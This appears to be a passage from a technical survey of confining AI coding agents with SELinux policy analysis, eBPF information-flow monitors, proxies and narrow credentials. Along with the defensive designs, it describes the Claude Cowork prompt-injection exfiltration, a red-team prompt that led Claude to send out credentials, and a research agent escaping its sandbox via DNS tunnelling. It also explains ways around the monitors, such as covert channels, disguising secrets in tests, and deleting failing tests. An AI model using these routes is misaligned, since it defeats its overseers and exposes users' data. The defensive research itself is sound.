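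Android phones also use a version of SELinux. *BigMAC* (Hernandez, Tian and colleagues, 2020) combined Android's SELinux rules with ordinary file permissions and capabilities, all taken from phone firmware. A graph of the SELinux rules alone includes paths that file permissions or capabilities block. Hernandez and colleagues found, among other things, a server process that could load modules into the kernel, and reported their findings to the manufacturers. *PolyScope* (Lee, Enck and colleagues, 2021) also combined several of Android's access policies, to narrow the possible attacks to those worth testing, and described two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

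Mordente, the most recent of these tools, compares two versions of a policy. *Differential Verification of Information Flow in SEAndroid Policies*, a 2026 preprint by Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, argues that most policies come without a written list of security goals. An analyst can still check whether an update lets more files influence critical ones. Earlier comparison tools worked on labels alone, but the same label can cover different files in different versions. Mordente therefore also reads the patterns that assign labels to paths, and works out which files each old label shares with each new one.

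| Policy | Allow rules | Time to build the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel, Android 14 | 41,296 | 7 minutes |
| Google Pixel, Android 16 | 45,104 | 8 minutes |
| Xiaomi 14T | 63,673 | 20 minutes |

Once the graphs were built, preparing a comparison took less than a minute, and answering seven questions about it took at most 22 seconds. The tests measured speed, and a large-scale search for weakened policies remains future work. The answers depend on which labels the analyst calls "untrusted" or "critical". In the tests, the researchers chose these labels partly by searching their names for those words.

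Before loosening a rule for an agent, an administrator could use the same kind of comparison to list the new flows the change would permit, without first defining a complete set of goals.

### What the proof leaves out

A graph of types doesn't show what happens inside a process, so the analysis assumes that a program may copy anything it reads into anything it writes. This assumption is cautious, but it makes some goals impossible to state. To push the agent's commits, `ssh` has to read the developer's private key and use the network, so the graph contains a path from the key to the network. It would contain the same path if `ssh` sent the key itself to the server.

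The proof covers only the operations that the analyst has listed as moving data. Mordente includes reading and setting a file's attributes, which a simpler tool might omit. Programs can also communicate through covert channels, which are side effects not designed for communication, such as how long a program takes or how full the disk is. If the agent can measure how long a test takes, a little information can pass from `test_t` to `agent_t` without any rule permitting it.

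Wrong labels are a more ordinary problem. If saving `.env` in an editor has left it with the repository's type, the proof about `agent_secret_t` is still correct, but the password is no longer in a file of that type. Including the labelling patterns, as Mordente does, would not reveal this, because they describe the label the file should have.

Proving that data must pass through a trusted intermediary also doesn't prove that the intermediary does its job. The test on the graph shows that reports reach the agent only through `redact_t`, but it would still pass if the redacting program copied every report unchanged. Somebody has to review or test that program separately, which is easier if the program is small. The 30 trusted types in the 2003 study give some idea of how much code such a review could involve on a whole system.

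The graph also has to include the agent's runtime, because it sends command output to the model's host, which gives data another path from `clean_t` to the network. If the runtime runs in an unconfined domain, which is allowed to do nearly everything, data from most types in the policy can reach most others through it.

### Possible flows and the agent's shell

A policy permits far more flows than programs ever produce. If it lets 20 services read and append to log files of the same type, the graph contains 380 flows from one service to another, although in practice perhaps none of the services reads another's entries. The graph also ignores the order of events. If the test runner always finished its report before it opened `.env`, the report could not contain the password, but the graph would still contain the path.

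For an ordinary service, an analyst can dismiss many of these paths by knowing what the program does. A printing service may be allowed to read a settings file and use the network, but it has no code for sending that file to a stranger. The path is still a risk because an attacker could add that code, but the attacker would first have to take over the service.

This reasoning doesn't work for an agent with a general-purpose shell, because a single command can copy any file the agent may read to any place it may write. Every program the agent starts in its own domain has the same permissions, so the graph has one node, `agent_t`, for Git, the compiler, a download tool and any script the agent writes. That node has every incoming and outgoing arrow that any of them needs.

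Giving each program its own domain, as with `test_t`, separates these permissions again, but only if the agent can't control what the program does. In the pull-request task, the agent edits the code that the test runner executes, so a full graph has a path from `agent_t` through the repository to `test_t`. An agent that follows malicious instructions could write a test that reads `.env` and disguises the password before printing it. Recognising a disguised password is much harder for the redacting program than finding one that a failed test printed by accident.

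The administrator could also take network access away from `agent_t` and give it to a separate program, running as `push_t`, that only pushes commits. The goal would be for every path from the agent to the network to pass through `push_t`. This helps with the branch property because the program can refuse to push to main and, unlike a `pre-push` script in the repository, can be protected by the policy from changes by the agent. It helps less with the secret, because the agent can put the password in a commit. For most projects, giving the tests a database with a throwaway password is probably simpler.

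## Tracking data and the order of events while the agent runs

A monitor that records the current run can take the order of events into account, which the graph of a SELinux policy cannot. It can let the agent use a report that the test runner finished before opening `.env`, and restrict the agent only if the test runner had already read the password when it wrote the report. To do this, the monitor has to store some information about every process and file the agent touches.

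### How labels spread in Flume and HiStar

Operating-system researchers built such monitors long before coding agents existed. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, give the example of a user, Bob, who wants to edit secret files with a text editor whose code he hasn't audited. Their system, Flume, runs on Linux and OpenBSD and attaches a label to Bob's secret data. It then guarantees four things about any program Bob hasn't chosen to trust:

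- A process that reads the secret files carries the label.
- A process with the label can write only to files and processes that also carry it.
- The process cannot remove the label.
- The process cannot send anything over the network.

Together these keep the secret on the machine whatever the editor does, because every step moves the data from one labelled place to another and the network is never one of them. For processes without special privileges, the secrecy check is a single condition. If $S_p$ is the set of secrecy labels on process *p*, then *p* may send data to *q* only if

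$$S_p \subseteq S_q$$

Flume treats a remote server as a process whose secrecy label is always empty, so a process with a non-empty secrecy label cannot send to it.

A label has to stay on a process because the kernel can't determine whether the process still holds data it read. The password may remain in its memory, perhaps encoded. Loading a different program clears the memory, but the old program can pass data to the new one in its arguments. Labels therefore accumulate, and eventually many processes carry labels for data that never influenced them. Security researchers call this over-tainting.

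Some person or process must therefore be able to declassify data, which means removing its label. In older systems only a security officer could do this. In Flume, the process that creates a label gets the right to remove it and can pass that right on. Bob's shell has this right, so it can show him the text on his terminal, but the editor it starts lacks it.

A year earlier, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues showed in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* how little code needs this right. Their example is ClamAV, a virus scanner of over 40,000 lines that has to read all of a user's files. On HiStar, their operating system, a 110-line program named `wrap` starts the scanner with a label that only `wrap` can remove, so the scanner's findings can reach the user only through `wrap`. Keeping the files private then depends on `wrap` and the kernel, and a bug in the scanner can't expose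 them. A malicious scanner could still leak data through covert channels, for example by varying its use of the processor.

Flume and HiStar require a process to request a label before it reads labelled data. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, explain that labels that rise automatically can leak information, because one process can learn something from whether another's label changed. But ordinary test runners have no support for labels and will never request one. The newer tools for agents raise labels automatically despite this leak.

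### Keeping labels in the kernel with eBPF

An eBPF program runs each time the kernel reaches the hook it is attached to, and it carries information from one event to the next in a map, a table that the kernel keeps between runs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two places to store labels. A map indexed by process number works on older kernels, but Linux reuses these numbers, so the program has to delete each entry when the process exits, or an unrelated new process may inherit its labels. Newer kernels let the program attach the label to the kernel's own record of the process or inode, and the label disappears with that record.

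The propagation rules are short. Here $L(x)$ is the set of labels on *x*:

| Event | What the eBPF program does |
|---|---|
| Process *p* starts a child *c* | $L(c) \leftarrow L(p)$ |
| *p* loads a new program | Keeps $L(p)$ and adds any label defined for that program |
| *p* reads file *f* | $L(p) \leftarrow L(p) \cup L(f)$ |
| *p* writes file *f* | $L(f) \leftarrow L(f) \cup L(p)$ |
| *p* connects to an address | Checks $L(p)$ against the rules; labels can also pass between *p* and the address |

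If each label is one bit of a 64-bit number, combining two sets of labels takes one machine instruction, which is fast enough to run on every read and write.

It is less clear whether a process should pass its mark to its parent when it exits. Agent-Warden, which only observes, does pass it on. ContractWarden, a later system from the same group that also refuses operations, deliberately doesn't. An exit status carries information, since a test runner's status may reveal whether the password in `.env` works. But if marks passed to the parent, one test run would mark the agent's shell and every command it started afterwards.

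### ActPlane's rules

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, combines these labels with conditions on the order of events. A rule identifies the source whose influence matters and the operation to watch for. It also sets an effect, and may add a condition on earlier events and a reason to show the agent. Two rules for the pull-request task might look like this, with `agent-run` as the launcher for the agent's commands:

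```
source AGENT  = exec "agent-run"
source SECRET = file "/home/dev/app/.env"

rule tested-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
           since write "/home/dev/app/**/*.py"
  because "Commit only once pytest passes on your latest edit."

rule keep-secret:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process may hold data from .env."
```

The effect can be `block`, `kill` or `notify`. With `block`, an eBPF program on an LSM hook refuses the operation before it happens, and the process keeps running and can try something else. This requires a kernel with BPF active as a security module, which ActPlane's loader has a function to check. With `kill`, the engine ends the process after the operation. This is early enough for the commit rule, because the rule matches when Git starts, before the commit is made. But a process killed for a forbidden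 write may already have changed the file. With `notify`, the operation goes ahead and the agent receives the reason. About two thirds of the clauses a language model wrote for ActPlane use only `notify`.

ActPlane records each match in a file, and the agent's runtime passes the corresponding explanation to the model, so the agent gets more information than the kernel's error code provides.

Zheng and colleagues contrast this with Tetragon and Tracee, two eBPF security tools that mostly evaluate one event at a time. Vigil, from the Vector Institute, likewise blocks individual file accesses, connections and child processes at LSM hooks, and follows the agent's process tree. Such a tool could deny `.env` to everything the agent starts, but it couldn't let the tests read `.env` and then block a connection from any process the data had reached.

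### The test property, step by step

The `unless` clause in `tested-commit` works like a gate that is closed when the agent starts:

| Event | Gate afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent edits `parser.py` | Closed |
| `pytest` exits with status 1 | Closed |
| The agent edits `parser.py` again, and `pytest` exits with status 0 | Open |
| The agent removes an unused line from `parser.py` | Closed |
| The agent runs `git commit` | Closed, so ActPlane kills Git and the model receives the reason |
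| `pytest` exits with status 0 | Open |
| The agent runs `git commit` | Open, and the commit goes through |

This is the two-state automaton that Schneider's theory requires, except that the monitor has to recognise its events from program names, exit codes and file paths. Small choices in the rule can make the gate close when it shouldn't or stay open when it should close. If the `since` pattern covered every file in the repository, `git add` would close the gate by writing to Git's own files, and the agent would have to run the tests again before it could commit. Because the pattern covers only `.py` files, the gate stays open when the agent changes a settings file that the tests depend on. Zheng and colleagues also don't list a hook for renaming, so an editor that saves by renaming a temporary file over `parser.py` might not close the gate.

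The rule can also misidentify the test run. A successful run of `pytest tests/test_parser.py` opens the gate, even though it tests only one file. `python -m pytest` runs the whole suite, but the gate stays closed when it succeeds because the program that starts is `python`. Likewise, the rule doesn't match a tool that commits through a library without starting `git`. The engine also doesn't evaluate file contents, so the gate opens if the agent makes the suite pass by deleting the failing test.

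A guard can also check the order of events above the kernel, in the agent's tool calls. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns the user's prompt for each task into a policy, written as a pattern of permitted tool calls. The policy's conditions can refer to earlier results, so it can allow a payment only to someone who appears in the transactions the agent has just listed. System calls don't expose that relation in a usable form. But a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, where a single tool call can run the tests, edit a file and commit.

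### The secret property, step by step

Suppose the user has loaded `keep-secret` before the agent starts.

1. The agent runs the tests. When `pytest` opens `.env`, it gets the label SECRET.
2. `pytest` writes `build/report.txt`, and the file gets the label too.
3. A library in the test suite tries to send usage statistics to its developers. The `pytest` process has the label, so the kernel refuses the connection.
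4. The agent pushes an earlier commit. Git and `ssh` have read nothing labelled, and the connection succeeds.

A rule that banned the whole process tree from the network after any process read `.env` would have blocked the push in step 4. Labels are more precise, but they don't guarantee that the secret stays on the machine. Zheng and colleagues promise only that a label on an object means information *may* have reached it through events the engine observes. If data reaches an object by a route the engine doesn't observe, the object gets no label.

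Labels also spread further than they should. If the agent adds `build/report.txt` to the next commit, the Git process reads a labelled file and then writes the index, Git's list of what the commit will contain. The index gets the label, and so do later Git commands that read it. The kernel may then block Git from pushing a harmless one-line fix, even if the report never contained the password.

The agent's runtime is harder to handle because it has to send command output to the model's host. If the label follows the output of `cat build/report.txt` to the runtime, the runtime can no longer open new connections, so the agent stops working. The user can exempt the model's host, but this allows the host to receive the password.

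### Rules the agent can add but not remove

ActPlane lets an agent write rules for itself while it works, because the agent often knows which command runs the tests. Every process belongs to a domain, and a child domain inherits all its parent's rules. The agent can add rules, but a check in the kernel rejects any change that would remove or weaken an inherited one. The check also rejects new labels that would satisfy an inherited `unless` clause. Rules loaded before the agent starts have higher authority than the rules it writes, even if another language model wrote them.

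The same hierarchy determines who may declassify data. Whoever writes a rule can clear its labels in their own domain and the domains beneath it, so the user can lift SECRET but the agent can't. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess to drop accumulated labels. This is only safe for labels the agent introduced. If a fresh subprocess could also drop SECRET, a process that had read the password could pass it on through that subprocess.

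### How well ActPlane worked

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 repositories. A coding agent wrote five traces (recorded stretches of work) for each rule, 190 in total. In two of the five, the agent complied with the rule but came close to breaking it. In the other three, it broke the rule directly in a tool call, in a script written earlier, or inside a file whose name looked harmless. The researchers replayed each trace and let an agent continue for up to five more steps. They counted the result as correct if an agent that broke the rule learned of the violation and could respond, or if a compliant agent could work undisturbed.

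| Check | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reviews each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks labels across tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. The tool-call checks caught almost none of the hidden violations, but ActPlane caught many because it follows the process. When the experiment used a different language model, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the ranking stayed the same.

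The gap between the last two rows comes mostly from the explanations, because the engine detected about three quarters of the violations either way. A language model judged the outcomes, and its instructions counted a violation as handled if the agent became aware of it, even if the agent never finished the task. A bare error code scores poorly by that standard even if the kernel has prevented the harm. But ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 compliant traces with explanations and in one without, probably because there is no notification to disturb the agent when it gets no message. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 wrong interventions.

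Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 50 random cases and in every case it had flagged as doubtful. However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and two of its three kinds of violation hide the action from the checks that ActPlane competes with. Detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7% after the researchers showed the rule-writing model what it had missed and let it revise the rules once. But they tested the revised rules on the same traces, so this doesn't show how well the rules would work on new ones.

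A larger test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that each require an unsafe action, such as sending out credentials. A language model read each task description and wrote a policy before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, and changes made inside a service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The task descriptions often named the dangerous files and commands, which made the policies easier to write than they would be for an attack hidden in a repository.

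ActPlane slowed a replay of 68 recorded tool actions by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Building the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer, and with 100 rules the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements.

### An outside test

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ActPlane against their own system, ContractWarden. A language model may suggest how ContractWarden should treat each sensitive file, but a person decides whether to allow access, deny it, or allow it but block network access afterwards. The command starts only once the kernel has the policy.

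ContractWarden passed 30 runs of each of 19 security tests. ActPlane, run once on each, passed nine, partly passed four and failed three. The other three didn't match its design. Most of ActPlane's shortfall came from differences in how the two systems define their rules and from a few gaps. For example, ActPlane checks a process when it connects, so a program that opens a connection before reading `.env` can still send data over that connection afterward. ContractWarden checks again at each send. ActPlane also didn't carry labels across local sockets between processes. The tests follow ContractWarden's threat model and leave out ordering rules, which are ActPlane's main strength.

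The speed results also differ from ActPlane's own. On programs that did little except open, read and close files, ActPlane added 33% to 61% overhead in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% directly on a fast computer. ContractWarden added 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the fast computer. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the 1.9% figure is closer to what its user would notice, but a large build or a search through many files could be much slower.

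ContractWarden has no way to declassify, so once a process has read a file marked for no network access, it can't send anything to an outside host until it exits. This also stops it from pushing a fix to GitHub. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this over-taints, and leave a trusted release mechanism to future work.

### Running a command before deciding about it

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) checks what a command actually did against a policy. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls, and holds outgoing web requests in a proxy. From the record, it infers a sequence of simple actions such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that server". If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the file changes to the real machine. It forwards a held request only if the policy allows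 everything up to that point.

Tether addresses the problem with the runtime by keeping a label for the agent's conversation as well as for each file. After `cp .env notes.txt`, the copy has the label but the conversation doesn't, because the model hasn't seen the contents. If a command prints a labelled file, the label passes to the conversation and then to anything the agent writes afterwards, since the model could be repeating what it read. Copying a public file over `notes.txt` removes its label along with its old contents.

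Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and proved seven guarantees about it. One is that data marked secret never reaches an outside host in any sequence of allowed actions, however long. The proofs cover the actions Tether infers, so they hold for the real machine only if those inferences are correct. An attacking agent at first succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether overlooked hard links. After the researchers fixed the gaps this exposed, the agent no longer succeeded.

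On two benchmarks of software and system-administration work, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison somewhat favors Tether, because its developers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work.

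Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as `grep -r`, which opens every file in a directory, including the secret ones. The system calls don't show whether a program used what it read, so Tether has to assume that it did. No tool that relies on system calls alone can avoid this. Finer tracking has to happen inside the programs. *AOHP* (2026), for example, describes an Android-based system whose labels follow individual values as the agent copies and combines them.

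The 344 attacks also exclude runs in which a command left processes running in the background or used a database. Tether doesn't yet model these operations, though it can refuse them altogether. Among the excluded runs, Sistla and colleagues judged that no monitor of this kind could catch 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, because the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent wrote. For example, an agent that weakens a password check in a file it is supposed to edit breaks no rule about labels or the order of events.

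## Effects produced on remote services

A coding agent's most lasting actions often take effect on other computers, as when it pushes commits to a hosting site, changes rows in a shared database or sends a message through a mail service. In the safety test of ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues attribute some of the misses to changes made inside a service. The kernel on the user's machine controls whether the agent may connect to a service, but the service determines what each request does.

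### What the kernel observes of a web request

Suppose the agent has pushed its fix and now calls GitHub's API, an interface for programs rather than people, to open the pull request. The kernel takes part in roughly these steps:

1. The program looks up the name `api.github.com`, usually by sending a message to a name server on port 53.
2. It creates a socket and calls `connect` with the numeric address it received and port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
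3. It exchanges messages with the server to agree on encryption keys. The opening message normally includes the server's name in readable form.
4. A library in the program's own memory encrypts the request, and the program passes the result to the kernel in `write` or `send` calls.

After the third step, the kernel handles encrypted bytes, so it can't read the request's method (such as GET or POST), path, or contents, or the token that identifies the caller.

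The size and timing of encrypted messages still reveal some information. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that one group reconstructed 27% of chat assistants' responses from message lengths, and that a separate tool could often identify which agent had produced some traffic. But these methods give only probable answers, and a push to a branch named `docs` has the same length as a push of the same commits to `main`.

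A monitor can read the request if it attaches an eBPF program to the encryption library instead of the kernel's network code. *AgentSight* (2025) does this and also records system calls, to connect the model's instructions with the machine's actions. *AgentLoupe* (2026) hooks `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions that programs using two common libraries call to send and receive encrypted data. Both tools observe traffic without blocking it. They also need to know which function to hook, so they could miss traffic from a program with its own encryption code, which an agent that writes and runs programs could create.

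### The request and the credential

In each row of this table, the kernel records the same connection for both actions, and only the size and timing of the encrypted data might differ.

| Two actions | Connection | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Push to `fix-test`, or push to `main` | GitHub, port 22 | The branch name sent by Git |
| Comment on a pull request, or merge it into main | GitHub's API, port 443 | The request's method and path |
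| Read a customer's row, or delete it | Database server, port 5432 | The statement in SQL, the database's query language |
| Save an email as a draft, or send it | Mail service, port 443 | The request's path |

A rule that uses only these records has to allow both actions in each row or refuse both, because their event traces are identical. The merge also shows that an agent can violate the branch property without pushing to main. GitHub performs the merge on its own servers, so main changes without any program on the user's machine running `git push` to main.

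The outcome also depends on the credential, the password, key or token that identifies the caller to the service. The statement `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 17` removes the row if the agent logged in as the database's owner, but fails if it logged in with a read-only account. Kernel rules can't refer to the account, because the program logs in over the same encrypted connection.

These effects are also harder to undo than changes to files. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock can discard a command's file changes but not its network effects. They suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the command's results, much as Tether does.

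### Files that left through an approved address

An egress allowlist is the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran its commands in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) that contained little more than the folder the user had selected. A proxy relayed the machine's network traffic only to domains on an allowlist, which included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's service.

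Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported on 14 January that the security company Prompt Armor had found a way for files to leave through that address. The attack went as follows:

1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions.
3. It uploaded other files from the folder to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
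4. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and let the upload through.
5. Anthropic's server stored the files in the attacker's account.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the incident and concedes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork kept the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, but this did not help either because the attacker had supplied a different key.

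Anthropic now prefers to think of the allowlist as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, because listing a domain lets the agent use every function reachable there. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could answer questions also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy that reads requests to its API. The proxy passes only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a key that arrives in a file. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a web address, since that could presumably send data out by another route. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request once it reaches the server. A program with full control of the virtual machine could therefore probably interfere with the proxy.

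Other allowlists permit far more. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. The list includes GitHub, an address where the monitoring company Datadog collects logs, and every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`. Anyone can open an Amazon account and create storage under that domain, so the entry covers strangers' storage as well as the downloads a developer needs. The GitHub entries also cover every repository the caller's credential can write to.

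### Local services and the confused deputy

A service on the same machine can also act for the agent. Many developers keep their SSH keys in `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to AI that uses the keys to prove the developer's identity to servers. Other programs send it requests over a local socket. A sandbox might hide the key file from the coding agent but leave this socket reachable so that Git can push. The coding agent then can't copy the key, but it can log in to any server that accepts the key and is reachable under the network rules.

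Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than its caller, and it uses that authority on the caller's behalf without checking what the caller may do. In the classic example, a compiler can write to a billing file that its users can't change. A user gives the billing file's name as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The kernel permits the write because the compiler has permission, and the kernel has no record that the user chose the name.

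The proposed threat model leaves this problem outside Landlock's guarantees, and Salaün calls exposing a service to a sandbox "a policy choice". The same applies when an unsandboxed program passes an open file into the sandbox, even if the sandbox's policy would have denied that access.

Landlock prevents one version of the problem. A sandboxed process may be allowed to write to a file but not shorten it. If it passes the open descriptor to an unsandboxed program, the restriction stays with the descriptor, according to Salaün's design document, so that program can't shorten the file through it either.

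The user can also keep the agent away from most local services. Landlock's right for local sockets with a path restricts connections to a server only if the server was created outside the sandbox, as Salaün explains in the user guide. The kernel can therefore refuse connections to Docker or `ssh-agent` while still letting a build tool connect to its own helper processes. Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs a seccomp filter to block local sockets, and Anthropic lists that filter as optional.

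Some services run outside the sandbox because they can't do their job inside it. Cowork at first ran its local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared protocol, inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved them to the host, partly because some have to work with local processes such as databases. It now treats them like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to enable. If a server can change a database on the host, it can do so at the agent's request, and the virtual machine's limits don't apply to the server.

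### Ports, addresses and names

The available remedies differ in what they can distinguish and in whom the user has to trust:

| Remedy | What its rules can distinguish | Property it helps with | What the user then has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port and address rules | Ports and servers | Secret, against unlisted servers | Every service on the list |
| Proxy that reads web requests | Methods, hosts and paths | Secret, and the merging part of branch | The proxy, which can read the traffic |
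| Proxy that holds the credentials | Anything the proxy checks, including branch names | Branch, and secret for the credentials it holds | The proxy and its checks |
| Narrow credential | Whatever permissions the service offers | Secret and branch, in part | The service's permission checks |
| Rules on the server | Branches, reviews and test results | Branch, and a version of test | The service, and anyone who can change its settings |

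None of these controls restores the guarantee that the user requested an action, because a service can check that the caller is allowed to upgrade a library but not that the user wanted the upgrade.

Landlock's network rules specify only ports, so a rule that permits port 5432 so the tests can use a local database also permits connections to a remote production database on that port. The example rule in Salaün's guide that opens port 53 for name lookups would permit messages to port 53 on any server.

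DNS lookups can carry data too. Name servers forward a lookup until it reaches the server responsible for that name, so the text of the name can reach an outsider. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report on a research agent in a training sandbox. The agent reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

Sandlock, which does check addresses, looks up each permitted name once, before the command starts, and lets the program connect only to the addresses it finds, so an attacker can't later redirect the name. Wildcard entries such as `*.amazonaws.com` therefore can't be used. Wang and Zheng still call address rules "necessary but not sufficient", partly because unrelated services can share an address.

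The case for enforcing network and file rules outside the model is strong. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants, and in this case the instruction came from the user. A rule blocking connections to unlisted servers would have stopped the upload whatever the reason for it, and a rule restricting file access could have kept Claude from reading the credentials.

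### A proxy that reads the request

To distinguish two requests to the same server, a proxy has to read them, and HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, exists to prevent anyone in between from doing that. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to its name. Programs accept the certificate only if an authority they trust signed it. A sandbox can read the traffic by becoming such an authority:

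1. The user or the sandbox creates a certificate authority and adds it to those that the sandboxed programs trust.
2. When a program connects to `api.github.com`, the sandbox redirects the connection to its proxy, which presents a certificate for that name signed by the new authority.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and compares it with the rules.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy forwards it to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.

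Sandlock inspects traffic to apply rules about methods, hosts and paths. Wang and Zheng made inspecting encrypted traffic optional because it requires sandboxed programs to trust a new certificate authority. Without this inspection, Sandlock falls back on address rules. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox filters by domain and, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

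For the pull-request task, two rules might look like this in a simplified notation:

```
allow POST api.github.com /repos/team/app/pulls
deny  PUT  api.github.com /repos/team/app/pulls/*/merge
```

The agent can then open a pull request but can't merge it through this path. Rules about paths work well when a service uses a separate path for each action, as many mail services do for saving and sending a draft. They don't work for a Git push over HTTPS, because Git sends every push to the same path, `/team/app.git/git-receive-pack`, and puts the branch names in the body. GitHub's GraphQL API also uses a single path for reading and changing data.

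Database traffic uses its own protocol instead of HTTP, so the proxy would need to parse that protocol. Even then, it might not be able to tell reads from deletions. In PostgreSQL, for example, a `SELECT` statement normally reads data, but it can call a stored function that deletes rows.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every password and file that passes through it, so a bug in it may do more harm than the leak the proxy was meant to prevent. Anthropic found that the virtual machine software and system-call filters it used had been dependable, but that the allowlist proxy it had written itself had failed.

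### Credentials the agent never holds

*Tracekit Box* warns that "a credential the agent can read is a credential the agent can send anywhere". A sandbox can avoid this by leaving the credential with an outside proxy that adds it to each request it approves.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a design for agents in healthcare. Its audit had found keys in shell settings, in configuration files that every user could read and in `.env` files. In the new design, a separate container holds all the keys. To call Anthropic's API, an agent sends the request to a local port, where a proxy adds the key and forwards it. The proxy also limits the destinations, the number of requests and their size. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy, but can't steal the keys to use later from another machine. The proxy acts as a deputy with more authority than the agent, so the protection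 depends on how well the proxy checks requests.

Enforcing the branch property requires checking the branch name. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how Claude Code on the web does this. Git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the push, for example to make sure that it goes only to the configured branch. Only then does it attach the real GitHub token and forward the push. Because the agent cannot tamper with the proxy, and the proxy reads the branch name that Git actually sends, the branch property is enforced for every push that goes through it. Merges through GitHub's API need a separate check.

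The sandbox must also stop the agent from using credentials it finds elsewhere. If the sandboxed code can connect to GitHub directly, a token hidden in a malicious file would let it write to the attacker's repository, as the foreign key did in Cowork. The git proxy therefore protects the secret only if the network rules block every other route to GitHub.

### Narrow permissions and rules on the server

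A user can also give the agent a credential with fewer permissions. A read-only database account allows reading but not deleting, whatever program the agent uses. Anthropic says an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can write to it. For email, this approach works only if the mail service has a permission that allows drafting but not sending.

GitHub can issue a token for a single repository with an expiry date, which protects the developer's other projects. But the permission to change a repository's contents covers all branches and merging pull requests. A token that lets the agent push to `fix-test` therefore also lets it push to `main` unless another rule forbids that.

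GitHub's branch protection lets maintainers require that every change to main come through a pull request that somebody else has approved. GitHub checks this when it receives the change, so the rule applies whether the change arrives over SSH, HTTPS or the API, or from a script that the agent wrote weeks ago. This comes close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every access, except that the monitor is on GitHub's servers and the user has to trust GitHub to run it. By default, repository administrators are exempt, so an agent that uses an administrator's token may be exempt too.

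The maintainers can also require the tests to pass on GitHub's machines before a merge. This avoids having to recognise the right test command on the developer's machine, and it tests the exact commit that will enter main. It doesn't prevent untested commits on the side branch, and a person still has to check that the agent hasn't weakened the tests.

The deputy problem also arises when a remote service runs a project's tests. If the service runs them on every push, code from the agent's branch runs there with whatever passwords the project has given its automated tests. A Landlock rule on the developer's laptop has no effect on that run. The project's settings on the service determine which branches may use those passwords.

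All of these server rules depend on the identity sent with the request. If the agent uses the developer's own token, GitHub can't reliably tell the agent's requests from the developer's, and it can't give the two different permissions. Cowork's virtual machine receives its own token for each session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's. Anthropic leaves open whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture of both.

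## The user's intent and authorisation

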